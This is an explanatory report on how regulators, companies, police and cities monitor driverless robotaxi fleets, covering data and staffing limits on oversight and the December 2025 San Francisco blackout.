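# Monitoring driverless vehicle fleets: why oversight bodies cannot observe every action, and what they can do instead

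## Who watches a driverless vehicle, and what can each watcher see?

A driverless vehicle fleet is a group of cars or trucks that one company runs on public roads with no human driver. The best-known examples are robotaxis, which passengers order through a phone app and which have either an empty driver's seat or none. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs a large robotaxi service in the United States, where it competes with Tesla and Amazon's Zoox. Pony.ai and Baidu's Apollo Go operate large fleets in China.

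In an ordinary taxi, the driver watches the road and can later describe what happened. Without a driver, two monitoring problems arise. The fleet operator, the company that runs the vehicles and holds their data, has to find out what its vehicles are doing. This is internal monitoring. In public oversight, a regulator has to find out whether the company runs its fleet safely. Oversight depends heavily on what the company has recorded, but the two can fail separately. A company may report everything it knows and still know too little about its vehicles, or it may know a great deal and report only a small part of it.

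### What makes a vehicle driverless

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver must supervise it the whole time, so it counts as driver assistance. At Level 3, the system drives in some conditions, and a person must take over on request. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within set conditions and stops the vehicle by itself if it cannot go on, so nobody has to take over. Level 5 would remove the set conditions. Today's robotaxi services operate at Level 4.

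The hardware and software that do this driving are the automated driving system (ADS). Its operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive, including roads, areas, speeds, hours and weather. A domain can shrink as well as grow. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo offered freeway trips in five of its markets until November 2026, when it withdrew from freeways everywhere.

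The level of automation also affects what information the authorities receive. According to ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble*, Tesla had to meet new crash-reporting requirements because its Austin service qualified as a higher level of automated driving than its earlier systems, even though a human safety monitor still rode in every car at the time.

People can help operate a driverless vehicle remotely in two ways. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. In remote assistance, a person advises a vehicle that continues to drive itself, for example by suggesting a way round an obstacle. California's April 2026 rules define the two roles separately, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Waymo says it uses no remote drivers.

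When the ADS cannot or should not continue a trip, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. "Minimal risk" refers to the vehicle's own situation, so the stop may still cause problems for others. If the vehicle stops in an active traffic lane and stays there until a person retrieves it or drives it away, the event is called an immobilisation. An immobilised vehicle may hold up a bus or a fire engine.

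### The authorities and their powers

In the United States, the federal government generally regulates vehicles and the states regulate driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and can order a recall. A recall of an ADS is usually a software update or a limit on operation, and rarely involves a visit to a workshop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes and recommends changes, but it cannot license a company or order a recall.

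Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards rather than approving new models before they go on the road. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* reports that Tesla self-certified the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, and that NHTSA opened an audit of the certification after the first Cybercabs entered service in Austin. The audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles.

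California also requires state permits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test or deploy driverless vehicles, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may run a commercial passenger service with them. Until April 2026, the DMV's only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a permit. So when vehicles run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, blocked emergency responders and froze at junctions in August 2023, the DMV negotiated with Cruise, which voluntarily halved its fleet. Since April 2026, new rules have let the DMV order a smaller fleet, shorter hours, a narrower operational design domain or a human on board. On 11 November 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways. The DMV has no authority outside California, and Waymo's nationwide withdrawal was the company's own decision.

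In the European Union, an approval authority must certify a type of automated vehicle before the manufacturer can put it on the market. China also requires permits in advance. After many Apollo Go vehicles stalled in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, the authorities stopped issuing new Level 4 licences and told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). Prior approval gives an authority more information before service begins, but it does not show what happens on each later trip.

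### One trip and its witnesses

Suppose a passenger takes a robotaxi across San Francisco. For most of the ride, the only detailed record is the vehicle's own log. The log can include the kinds of data that the DMV may request after a police complaint: video, the distance and relative speed of objects in the vehicle's path, the vehicle's speed and acceleration, and its braking and steering commands. The passenger sees the street and feels the braking, but cannot tell which objects the ADS has recognised.

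Waymo's remote assistance staff do not continuously monitor a vehicle or a set of vehicles either, according to *Advice, not control* (2026). About 70 assistants were on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. They answer requests from the ADS. If a delivery van blocks the lane, for example, the ADS can send a question to the remote centre, an assistant replies with advice, and the ADS uses the advice or rejects it. This works for problems that the ADS detects, but if it misclassifies a closed lane as open, it may not send a request.

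The company's safety analysts replay the stored data later. They have more time than a remote assistant, but they cannot replay every ride in full, so they rely on triggers, which are rules that mark a moment in the data for storage, an alert or human review. Hard braking is an obvious candidate. A wrong action that sets off no trigger is an undetected error, and the company may keep or delete the record of it without any analyst having looked at it.

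Further along the route, the traffic lights have failed and a police officer is directing traffic by hand. The officer sees how the vehicle behaves and knows what each hand signal meant, but not how the ADS interpreted it. One of Waymo's November 2026 recalls followed a collision in which a vehicle had obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. An investigator needs both the officer's account and the vehicle's log to explain such a collision.

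Under California's rules, an officer who believes that the vehicle has broken a traffic law can issue a "notice of noncompliance". The officer leaves it in the vehicle with the registration and insurance papers, and the company must pass it on to the DMV. The police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the regulator relies on the company to forward a complaint against itself. The California State Assembly paper notes that the rules specify no penalty for the violation.

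When a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and stays there, other road users and the city's emergency dispatchers may notice before any regulator does. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority gave the CPUC evidence from 911 calls about stops that had lasted from minutes to hours. It warned that the calls probably covered only a fraction of the cases, because most reports concerned stops late at night, when few people are about, and because many witnesses would not think to call 911 about a stationary car. The DMV had even less information, because before the 2026 rules it learned of immobilisations only through social media and the news. Companies must now report them, including how long the vehicle was stopped and whether it was in the way of emergency services.

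Passengers and police were also early witnesses in Wuhan. Caixin Global (2026) described passengers climbing out into traffic, some of them stranded on an expressway, and police stepping in. Two days after the stall, Baidu had not given details of its scale or cause.

If the San Francisco ride ends without incident, it reaches the DMV only as part of a mileage total. Crashes are recorded in more detail. A federal order makes companies report certain ADS crashes to NHTSA, as Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) noted, and the Assembly paper counts 927 such reports in twelve months. The public may see less than NHTSA does. In February 2026, EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) found that Tesla's crash descriptions were blacked out in the public database as confidential business information, while Waymo and Zoox gave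 detailed ones. The NTSB investigates only a few crashes. It is investigating one from January 2026, in which a Waymo vehicle struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA has opened its own inquiry into that crash.

In general, the people who see an event as it happens cannot access the logs, while the authorities that can demand the logs learn of the event later, often from the company.

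| Watcher | How soon it learns of an event | What more it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance staff | Within seconds, if the ADS sends a request | Live contact with the vehicle; in California, they must be able to immobilise it |
| Company safety analysts | After the data reach the company | Anything the company has stored |
| Passenger | At once | Nothing by right; can complain to the company, the police or a regulator |
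| Police officer | At once, if present | Can issue a notice; generally needs the company's consent or a court order for recordings |
| City agencies | Minutes to hours, mainly through emergency calls | No control over state permits; emergency officials can tell a company to keep its vehicles out of an area |
| California DMV | 24 or 72 hours after the company receives a police notice; later for routine reports | Can request video and control data, and can restrict or withdraw a permit |
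| CPUC | Through company filings and public complaints | Can demand data as a condition of passenger service |
| NHTSA | Days to weeks for crash reports, depending on severity | Can compel documents and answers, and order a recall |
| NTSB | After a crash that it chooses to investigate | Can subpoena evidence; can only recommend changes |

The delays in the table apply only to events that somebody has noticed and that a reporting rule covers. A company can still be legally responsible for an action that none of these watchers saw.

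### The fleets in late 2026

Waymo's fleet grew by about half in nine months. The company reported 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. In June, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026) reported a recall of more than 3,800. In November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported two more, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. In February the fleet provided over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week, or roughly 133 rides and 1,330 miles per vehicle. At that rate, 4,488 vehicles would provide almost 600,000 rides and drive about six million miles a week. Some of the recalled vehicles may be in testing or under repair, and the freeway halt has removed some trips, so over half a million rides a week is a safer estimate.

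The best public count of Tesla's robotaxis comes from Texas, where state law requires operators to disclose their fleets. Tesla Mag's *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y* counted 1,556 Tesla robotaxis on the state register on 25 November 2026. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reported that Tesla added 285 Cybercabs a day later, bringing the Cybercab total to 1,107. If the number of Model Ys did not change, Tesla then had 1,841 registered robotaxis in the state. Waymo had 1,321 there on 17 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026).

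However, registration is a poor measure of activity. Riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs. Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026) notes that the register covers the vehicles a company may run, not how many are carrying riders, in which cities, or on how many trips. A regulator or researcher needs that information to calculate a crash rate.

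Zoox is at an earlier commercial stage. In 2026 NHTSA granted it an exemption that lets it charge for rides in Las Vegas in vehicles built without driver's controls.

In China, Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026 and aimed for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its third-quarter results (Pony AI, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, 2026). Apollo Go completed 3.2 million orders in the first quarter of 2026, an average of about 246,000 a week, with a weekly peak above 350,000 in March, but Caixin Global (2026) noted that its fleet size remained undisclosed. Baidu (2026) later reported about 34 million autonomous kilometres for the third quarter, or some 1.6 million miles a week, and a presence in 30 cities.

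## Why can no one watch every action of a driverless fleet?

Five limits prevent anyone from observing a whole fleet. People can attend to only so much, vehicles record more data than they can send or keep, and many driving actions are hard to judge. Outsiders also have only partial legal access to the records, and continuous street video intrudes on the privacy of everyone in view. Unlimited money would pay for enough watchers and most of the data capacity, but people would still have to decide what counts as an unsafe action, who may demand the records, and how much a government should film public streets.

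### Human attention

If each of the 4,488 vehicles in Waymo's November 2026 recalls drove 12 hours a day, the fleet would drive 53,856 hours a day. Assigning one person to watch each vehicle, in eight-hour shifts without breaks, would take 6,732 watchers a day, or about 9,400 employees working five days a week. On average, 2,244 of them would be watching at any moment, whereas Waymo has about 70 remote assistants.

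The number of watchers needed grows in proportion to the fleet. Waymo (2026) says its factory near Phoenix is scaling up towards a capacity of tens of thousands of vehicles a year. Every extra 10,000 vehicles would need another 15,000 watchers a day. This would be expensive but not impossible, since a conventional taxi company already pays a driver for every moving car.

A remote watcher can take in only part of what a vehicle's sensors record. Waymo's sixth-generation vehicles have 13 cameras, six radar units and four lidar units, which measure distance with laser light (Waymo, 2024). Nobody can follow 13 video feeds at once, and people need software to turn lidar and radar data into a picture.

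Watchers would also get bored, because known errors are so rare. According to Rivers, Waymo's recall documents list 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November 2026. If each vehicle drove 12 hours a day, the fleet drove for about 2.15 million vehicle-hours in those 40 days, or 196,000 hours per known incident. Someone who watched one vehicle at a time for 1,800 hours a year would see an incident about every 109 years. Watchers would see incidents more often if they watched only freeway trips, and Waymo may have missed some, but most shifts would still be uneventful.

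Even an alert watcher would often be too late to prevent an error. The vehicle makes its real-time driving decisions on board, within milliseconds, according to Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026). *Managing Bandwidth* (2024), a paper on moving some of this computing to remote data centres, puts human reaction times at about 0.39 to 1.2 seconds. At 30 mph, a vehicle travels 5 to 16 metres in that time, and any delay in the video link adds to the distance.

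A remote watcher can have very little time to react. The California State Assembly paper describes an October 2021 crash in California in which a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its ADS shutting down. Small rounding errors had apparently caused a diagnostic function to register a location fault that did not exist. A watcher would have had a second or two to react, and the video would not have shown the cause.

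### More data than the network can carry

An operator could instead try to record everything and review it later. Waymo's 2026 hardware descriptions give no data rate, but researchers have published estimates for driverless vehicles in general. *Managing Bandwidth* gives more than 8 gigabits a second, or 3.6 terabytes an hour. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026), a survey of vehicle computing, gives several terabytes an hour, depending on the sensors. *Behavior Forests* (2024), a paper on selecting which driving data to keep, gives a lower estimate, which works out at about 0.4 terabytes per vehicle-hour across all the cars in Germany.

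Moving vehicles have to upload through the mobile network. *Managing Bandwidth* notes that 5G networks are meant to give users at least 50 megabits a second for uploads. The results below apply the estimates to Waymo's 53,856 vehicle-hours a day.

| Quantity | Higher data rate | Lower data rate |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle records in an hour | 3.6 terabytes | 0.4 terabytes |
| The fleet records in a day | 194 petabytes | 21 petabytes |
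| The fleet can send while driving, per day | 1.2 petabytes | 1.2 petabytes |
| Share of the data that it can send | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| Time to upload one hour of driving | 160 hours | About 18 hours |

A faster connection would shorten uploads, but vehicles would still produce data faster than they could send it. At 200 megabits a second, the speed used for comparisons in *Managing Bandwidth*, an hour of driving at the higher data rate would still take 40 hours to upload. At the paper's US consumer price of $0.75 a gigabyte, using every vehicle's 50-megabit link at full capacity would cost about $900,000 a day, although a fleet operator would probably pay much less.

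Compression helps most with video. At an assumed 4 megabits a second per camera, 13 reduced-quality streams would need 52 megabits a second, so a vehicle with good reception could only just send a watchable view in every direction. For lidar, *Statistical Analysis and End-to-End Performance Evaluation of Traffic Models for Automotive Data* (2025) calculates that a single raw stream takes 240 megabits a second. According to the same paper, lidar has no accepted compression standard, and compression can make object detection less accurate. An investigator needs lidar data to find out what the vehicle measured, rather than what the street looked like.

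The vehicle could unload its data at a depot instead of sending it all over the air. If it spends the other 12 hours of the day there, an 8-gigabit cable could empty its drives in time, or staff could swap the drives by hand. At the higher rate, the company would then add about 71 exabytes (71 million terabytes) to its archive every year. Storing that much is mainly a question of cost. Transmitting all the data live is harder, because it depends on the capacity of the local mobile network.

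### What the vehicle deletes

Because operators have limited budgets, researchers have worked on ways to filter the data on board. *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes software in the vehicle that assesses each segment of a drive for novelty, uncertainty or how critical the situation was, keeps the segments that score well and removes the rest early. The software collects training data for the next version of the driving software, so a regulator looking for evidence of errors might choose different segments.

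Such a system can simply record in a loop, overwriting the oldest data with new data. When a trigger fires, the vehicle copies the surrounding minutes to protected storage. If the loop holds 20 terabytes (an assumed size), a vehicle recording at the higher rate overwrites its data after about five and a half hours of driving. At the lower rate, the data last for about 50 driving hours, or four days.

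A robotaxi might pass a cyclist too closely at eight in the morning without braking or swerving, so that no trigger saves the full recording. If the cyclist complains that evening, the vehicle may already have overwritten it. A regulator can still order the company to hand over what it has, but neither a court order nor better software can recover the overwritten images. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* points out that liability rules, safety investigations and software training all require companies to retain event data. A company must know that an event occurred before it can retain that data.

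The choice of trigger therefore determines which errors leave a detailed record. *Behavior Forests* cites Tesla's "shadow mode", which records data when a human driver departs from the path the software predicted. A vehicle with no driver cannot make this comparison. A trigger based on uncertainty may miss mistakes the ADS makes with high confidence.

The vehicle can still keep a much smaller log of every trip, containing its position, speed, commands and a list of the objects the ADS detected. This log shows where the vehicle went and how hard it braked, but the object list reflects the ADS's interpretation of the scene. If the ADS missed a row of traffic cones, the list will omit them too, and an analyst would need the images or an outside record of the roadworks to discover the mistake.

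### Why complete data would not be complete observation

Even if a company kept everything, it would have to decide what counts as one action, because driving has no natural unit. Waymo's fleet provides more than 70,000 rides a day. If the ADS revises its plan ten times a second (again an assumption), the fleet also makes about 1.9 billion planning decisions a day. A company that said 99.99% of a day's actions were safe could therefore mean that seven rides were unsafe or that over 190,000 planning decisions were.

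The way a reviewer divides up a drive can also hide an error. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymo vehicles that stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm. A reviewer who treated the stop and the restart as separate actions would find a correct stop followed by an ordinary start. To see the violation, the reviewer would need to consider the whole encounter, including the state of the bus throughout.

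Many errors can be detected only by comparing what a vehicle did with what was actually around it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that Waymo vehicles could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed, because the automated driving system might fail to recognise the zone or might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A reviewer who saw only the vehicle's speed and steering could think it was driving normally along a freeway.

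People at the scene may find the error obvious. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, and quotes a passenger, Elliot Slade, who said his car sped up despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance. He could tell something was wrong, but not whether the ADS had missed the zone or had recognised it and entered anyway. Engineers need to know which happened, because the two faults need different repairs.

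Even good video does not necessarily show what the driving software received, since the software may not use the same images that a person would review. ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo's chip compresses processed images with some loss of detail and gives its models only the parts they need. The presentation was about processing, not about what Waymo stores, but an analyst who can see a cone clearly in a recording should not assume that the models received an equally clear picture of it.

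A check against traffic law would also miss some dangerous driving. Braking is legal, but a vehicle that brakes hard without good reason can cause a rear-end collision. According to the Assembly paper, NHTSA opened an investigation of Cruise in 2023 after complaints about inappropriate hard braking and several such collisions, and closed it in August 2024 after a software recall.

Overtaking slow traffic is normally acceptable too. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a Waymo vehicle that tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which police cars deliberately slow all the traffic on a freeway. Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. A reviewer can easily identify driving on the shoulder as an error afterwards, but has to know why the traffic was slow to recognise that trying to overtake was already a mistake.

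More money could pay for experienced reviewers and for independent cameras at roadworks. The reviewers would still need to agree on how close is too close, and on how cautiously a vehicle can drive before it endangers the traffic behind it.

### Could machines review everything?

One possible reply is that software could check every second of every trip without human watchers. Review software has advantages over the ADS because it can spend longer analysing each moment and can use data recorded afterwards. If a distant shape later turns out to be a cone, the software can go back and check when the vehicle should have recognised it.

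It can also run on more powerful computers. In *Managing Bandwidth*, an accurate object-detection model took almost two seconds per image on the kind of Nvidia chip built for vehicles, and a tenth of a second on a data-centre chip. If 13 cameras each supplied ten images a second, running that model on a full day of Waymo's driving would take about 29,500 data-centre chips working around the clock, and cost about $1.8 million a day at the paper's rental price. A company could cut this cost considerably by checking fewer images or processing them in batches.

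Machine review could therefore solve much of the attention problem. It solves less of the data problem, because software in a data centre needs the recordings, while software in the vehicle has to share its limited computing power. People still have to define what counts as unsafe, by writing rules or labelling examples for the review software to learn from. If the company trains that software on the same data as the ADS, both may misread the same unusual road layout. The software's error rate also matters, because people have to deal with its false alarms and will not hear about the errors it misses.

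A regulator also needs to know who runs the software. If the company runs it and passes on the results, the regulator has received another company report and has not observed the fleet directly.

### Legal access and the capacity to use it

The company has the fullest access because it owns the vehicles. In both recall reports, Waymo identified the affected vehicles from information it already held as their owner.

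NHTSA and California's DMV can request particular records, and the DMV can now act against a company that fails to answer a preliminary request for information. These powers do not give either agency a live feed. A legislature could require one, so legal access depends more on politics than on money, but the regulator would then need staff to monitor it.

Crash reports alone create a considerable workload. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* forecast 9,574 submissions a year from about 110 companies: 5,425 initial reports of ADS crashes, 3,704 of crashes involving Level 2 driver assistance, and 445 updates. The ADS forecast is almost six times the 927 crashes that the Assembly paper counts over twelve months, so NHTSA may be allowing for rapid growth, or its estimate may be too high.

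NHTSA estimates that a company needs about two hours to prepare a report. If the agency spent the same time reading each one, the work would take 10 or 11 full-time staff, which a small office could manage. By contrast, one person would need about 30 working years to watch a single day of Waymo's driving.

Regulators also have to follow up on the reports they read. In 2025, NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five, partly because it often did not follow up for several days. The agency said it can respond sooner to particularly noteworthy crashes because most companies contact it directly about them, which means its fastest source of information is voluntary.

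In California, the DMV has to oversee 36 companies with permits to test with a driver and six with permits to test without one. The April 2026 rules also gave it more reports to read, including some on system failures. The Assembly paper describes the new duties in detail but does not give the number of DMV employees who will carry them out.

### The privacy cost of continuous street video

A government that required a live feed and hired enough people to watch it would acquire a powerful surveillance system. Waymo says its vision system can see everywhere at once, with 17-megapixel cameras that pick out detail in deep shadow. The vehicles also carry external microphones to detect sirens. According to Waymo's privacy policy, most riders must use a Google account, from which the company obtains their name, email address and profile picture.

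Riders can choose another form of transport, but pedestrians, cyclists and people who live along the route cannot avoid being recorded. When thousands of vehicles pass through the same streets every day, software could link repeated sightings of a face or number plate and reveal who visits a clinic, a mosque or a political meeting. Wider and more detailed coverage for safety purposes also makes it easier to track people.

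A permanent government feed would reduce privacy even though the company already films these streets. Unlike the company, the government can arrest and prosecute the people in the recordings. The feed would also let police watch without the consent or court order they generally need now.

Blurring faces and number plates would reduce the harm to bystanders' privacy, but it would also remove some safety evidence, such as whether a pedestrian had looked towards the vehicle. A person's clothing and regular route might still identify them. Deleting footage early also protects bystanders, but an investigator may need it weeks later, when a complaint or a pattern of similar incidents emerges.

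A less intrusive arrangement would leave the recordings with the company and let a regulator demand short clips of particular events. This would keep most bystanders out of government files, but the regulator could review only events that somebody had noticed and whose recordings the company had kept.

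## How many vehicles can remote staff look after?

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Nobody can follow 43 vehicles at once, but Waymo's agents don't need to, because they act only when the ADS sends a request. How many vehicles one agent can support depends on how often requests arrive, how long each one takes, and how many arrive at the same time.

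### From request to answer

Much of what the public knows about this work comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward J. Markey. The driverless-truck company Aurora replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Markey's office published that letter in one file with replies from Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Nuro, Motional and May Mobility.

According to Waymo's letter, the automated driving system (ADS) sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed alone. The request goes to a free agent certified for that type of task. Motional's agents can see the view from the exterior cameras and sensors but not the cabin, while Zoox's tool also shows the ADS's planned next move. The agent answers a question or suggests a path, and the ADS checks the suggestion against its current view of the road before following, delaying or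 rejecting it. In Waymo's example, a vehicle delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The agent then returns to a general pool to wait for a request from any other vehicle.

Waymo says its agents answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the ADS resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent replies. But Waymo (2026) told the CPUC in a filing that a vehicle requesting confirmation at a dark traffic light waits until an agent has dealt with the request, even if none is free at first.

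The 70 agents cannot all do the same work. The simplest tasks include checking whether a cabin is clean, and harder ones include finding a path round an obstacle. Only the Event Response Team, which works entirely in the United States, handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. The agents in the Philippines, about half of the total, cannot take over that work if several collisions happen at once.

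Tesla gives its remote staff more control. If all other measures fail and a vehicle has slowed to 2 mph or less, they may drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped vehicle to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 Waymo had used it only in training.

Waymo reports a median one-way latency (the time data take to travel between vehicle and agent) of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 30 mph, a vehicle covers about 2 metres in the shorter time and 3.4 metres in the longer. This delay would matter a great deal to someone steering remotely, but much less to an agent advising a stationary car, which may lose far more time waiting for a free agent.

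### What the companies would not tell Markey

All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey something about how they train and vet their remote staff, and several gave details of shifts and breaks. But they all refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The office concluded that the public cannot judge how autonomous the vehicles are.

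Waymo replied that the figure was a trade secret and that the raw number of requests was "not material" to the performance of its ADS. It said requests per mile had fallen but gave no figures. May Mobility argued that companies do not measure interventions in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead. Motional disclosed that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. Without the totals, nobody outside Motional can tell whether its vehicles now need less help overall.

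The companies are right that a high number of requests does not prove that an ADS is unsafe, because a cautious system may request help it hardly needs, while a worse one may drive on without requesting any. A regulator judging staffing levels would learn more from how many requests leave a vehicle waiting and how long the longest 1% of those waits last. None of the published letters includes either figure.

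Markey's office also compared latencies. One-way averages ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and the worst cases reached 333 milliseconds at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The office treats the variation as a safety risk and cites research in which a 300-millisecond delay made remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what latency is dangerous for remote assistance, so the numbers alone do not show that any of the services is unsafe.

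The office has a stronger objection to the companies' main assurance. Every company claimed its ADS would ignore dangerous advice, but a Waymo vehicle had illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it a wrong answer.

Waymo's letter classes the ratio of agents to vehicles as confidential, but it also gives the fleet and staff numbers needed to calculate the overall ratio. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put the fleet at around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles by October 2026. With 70 agents, that would be 57 to 64 vehicles per agent, but Waymo had said it would adjust its staffing as the rate of requests changed.

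### The arithmetic of a queue

The average number of busy agents equals the number of vehicles times the requests each vehicle makes per hour times the hours an agent spends on each request. The table applies this formula to 3,000 vehicles, all on the road at once. The request rates and handling times are assumptions, because Waymo has not published its figures. Both cover only requests that an agent has to deal with.

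| Requests per vehicle | Time per request | Requests per hour, whole fleet | Agents busy on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every two hours | 1.5 minutes | 1,500 | 37.5 |
| One an hour | 1.5 minutes | 3,000 | 75 |
| One an hour | 3 minutes | 3,000 | 150 |
| Four an hour | 3 minutes | 12,000 | 600 |

In the first case, 70 agents are plenty. If vehicles send requests independently, the number of busy agents averages 37.5, with a standard deviation of about 6 (the square root of the average). It would stay between 25 and 50 about 95% of the time and almost never reach 70. Doubling the rate of requests would overload the team.

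In the last case, the company would need one agent for every five vehicles. With only 70 agents, unfinished work would grow by 530 agent-minutes every minute. A vehicle that joined the queue after ten minutes would wait about 76 minutes for an answer, unless other vehicles solved their own problems and withdrew their requests. This cannot be Waymo's normal workload, because its answers normally take seconds, but a fleet could face such a workload for an hour or two during a crisis.

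The calculation for the first case depends on the requests being independent. When one vehicle meets a blocked lane, a vehicle across town is usually no more likely to need help. But a power cut causes the same problem for hundreds of vehicles within minutes.

Suppose that 37.5 agents are busy with ordinary requests and another 32.5 are free when 829 vehicles each send one extra request at the same moment. (That many Waymo vehicles drove through the area of San Francisco's blackout in December 2025, though not all at once.) At 1.5 minutes each, the extra requests amount to about 1,240 minutes of work. The free agents would need 38 minutes to clear them, and the last vehicle would wait for most of that time. If the fleet drove for 12 hours that day, it would make 18,000 ordinary requests, so the surge would add less than 5% to the daily total. The company could truthfully report the same ratio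 of vehicles to agents, and almost the same workload, as on a quiet day.

A robotaxi waiting for help can also create new requests. If it stops at a junction, it blocks the cars behind it, and some of those may be robotaxis that then need help too. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that images of the San Francisco blackout showed some robotaxis blocking others. To clear such a jam, agents may have to free particular vehicles first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each vehicle as a separate case.

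### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights began to fail around noon. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and for several hours they had no notable problems, according to the company's CPUC filing. At about 5 pm, the vehicles' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, and agents took longer to answer. Some vehicles waited at dark junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

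Between noon and 11 pm, the fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. The vehicle drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo cautioned that the total includes stops in ordinary congestion and behind other stationary vehicles, so not every stop was a failure at a dark traffic light. Waymo had only 829 vehicles in the area during those hours, so many must have stopped more than once. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) therefore overstated the number of vehicles when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled.

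According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve vehicles manually in at least 63 cases, which fits Waymo's figure of just under 4% of stops. SFCTA also reports that at least three vehicles directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. In its filing, Waymo mentions only two vehicles that first responders moved themselves and declines to speculate about first responders' wider experience. Investigators can use Waymo's logs to see where its cars stood and for how long, but they need the city's evidence to learn whom the cars delayed.

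The city also had trouble reaching the company. Mary Ellen Carroll of San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management told a hearing that dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The California State Assembly paper notes that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the company clear its vehicles from the streets.

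Thirty-one calls in an evening should not overwhelm a hotline. If they had all come within six hours and each had taken ten minutes, they would have kept less than one person busy on average. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in vehicle requests had also delayed answers on the hotline. This suggests that a few people assigned only to emergency calls could have prevented most of the delay, even during the surge.

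Three days after the blackout, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the company's vehicles had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. It blamed a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, and explained that Waymo had introduced the confirmation procedure out of caution when its service was smaller. Although the procedure made each vehicle safer and had worked in earlier, smaller outages, it created a bottleneck once hundreds of vehicles followed it at the same time.

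Since the outage, Waymo has made it possible for staff to mark a region as blacked out, and vehicles there no longer need to send a request before crossing a dark junction, according to product manager Chinmay Jain in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). An internal alert now warns staff when requests about failed traffic lights suddenly increase. Such an alert might have shortened the 55 minutes that passed on 20 December between the rise in requests and the suspension of service. Waymo has also given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

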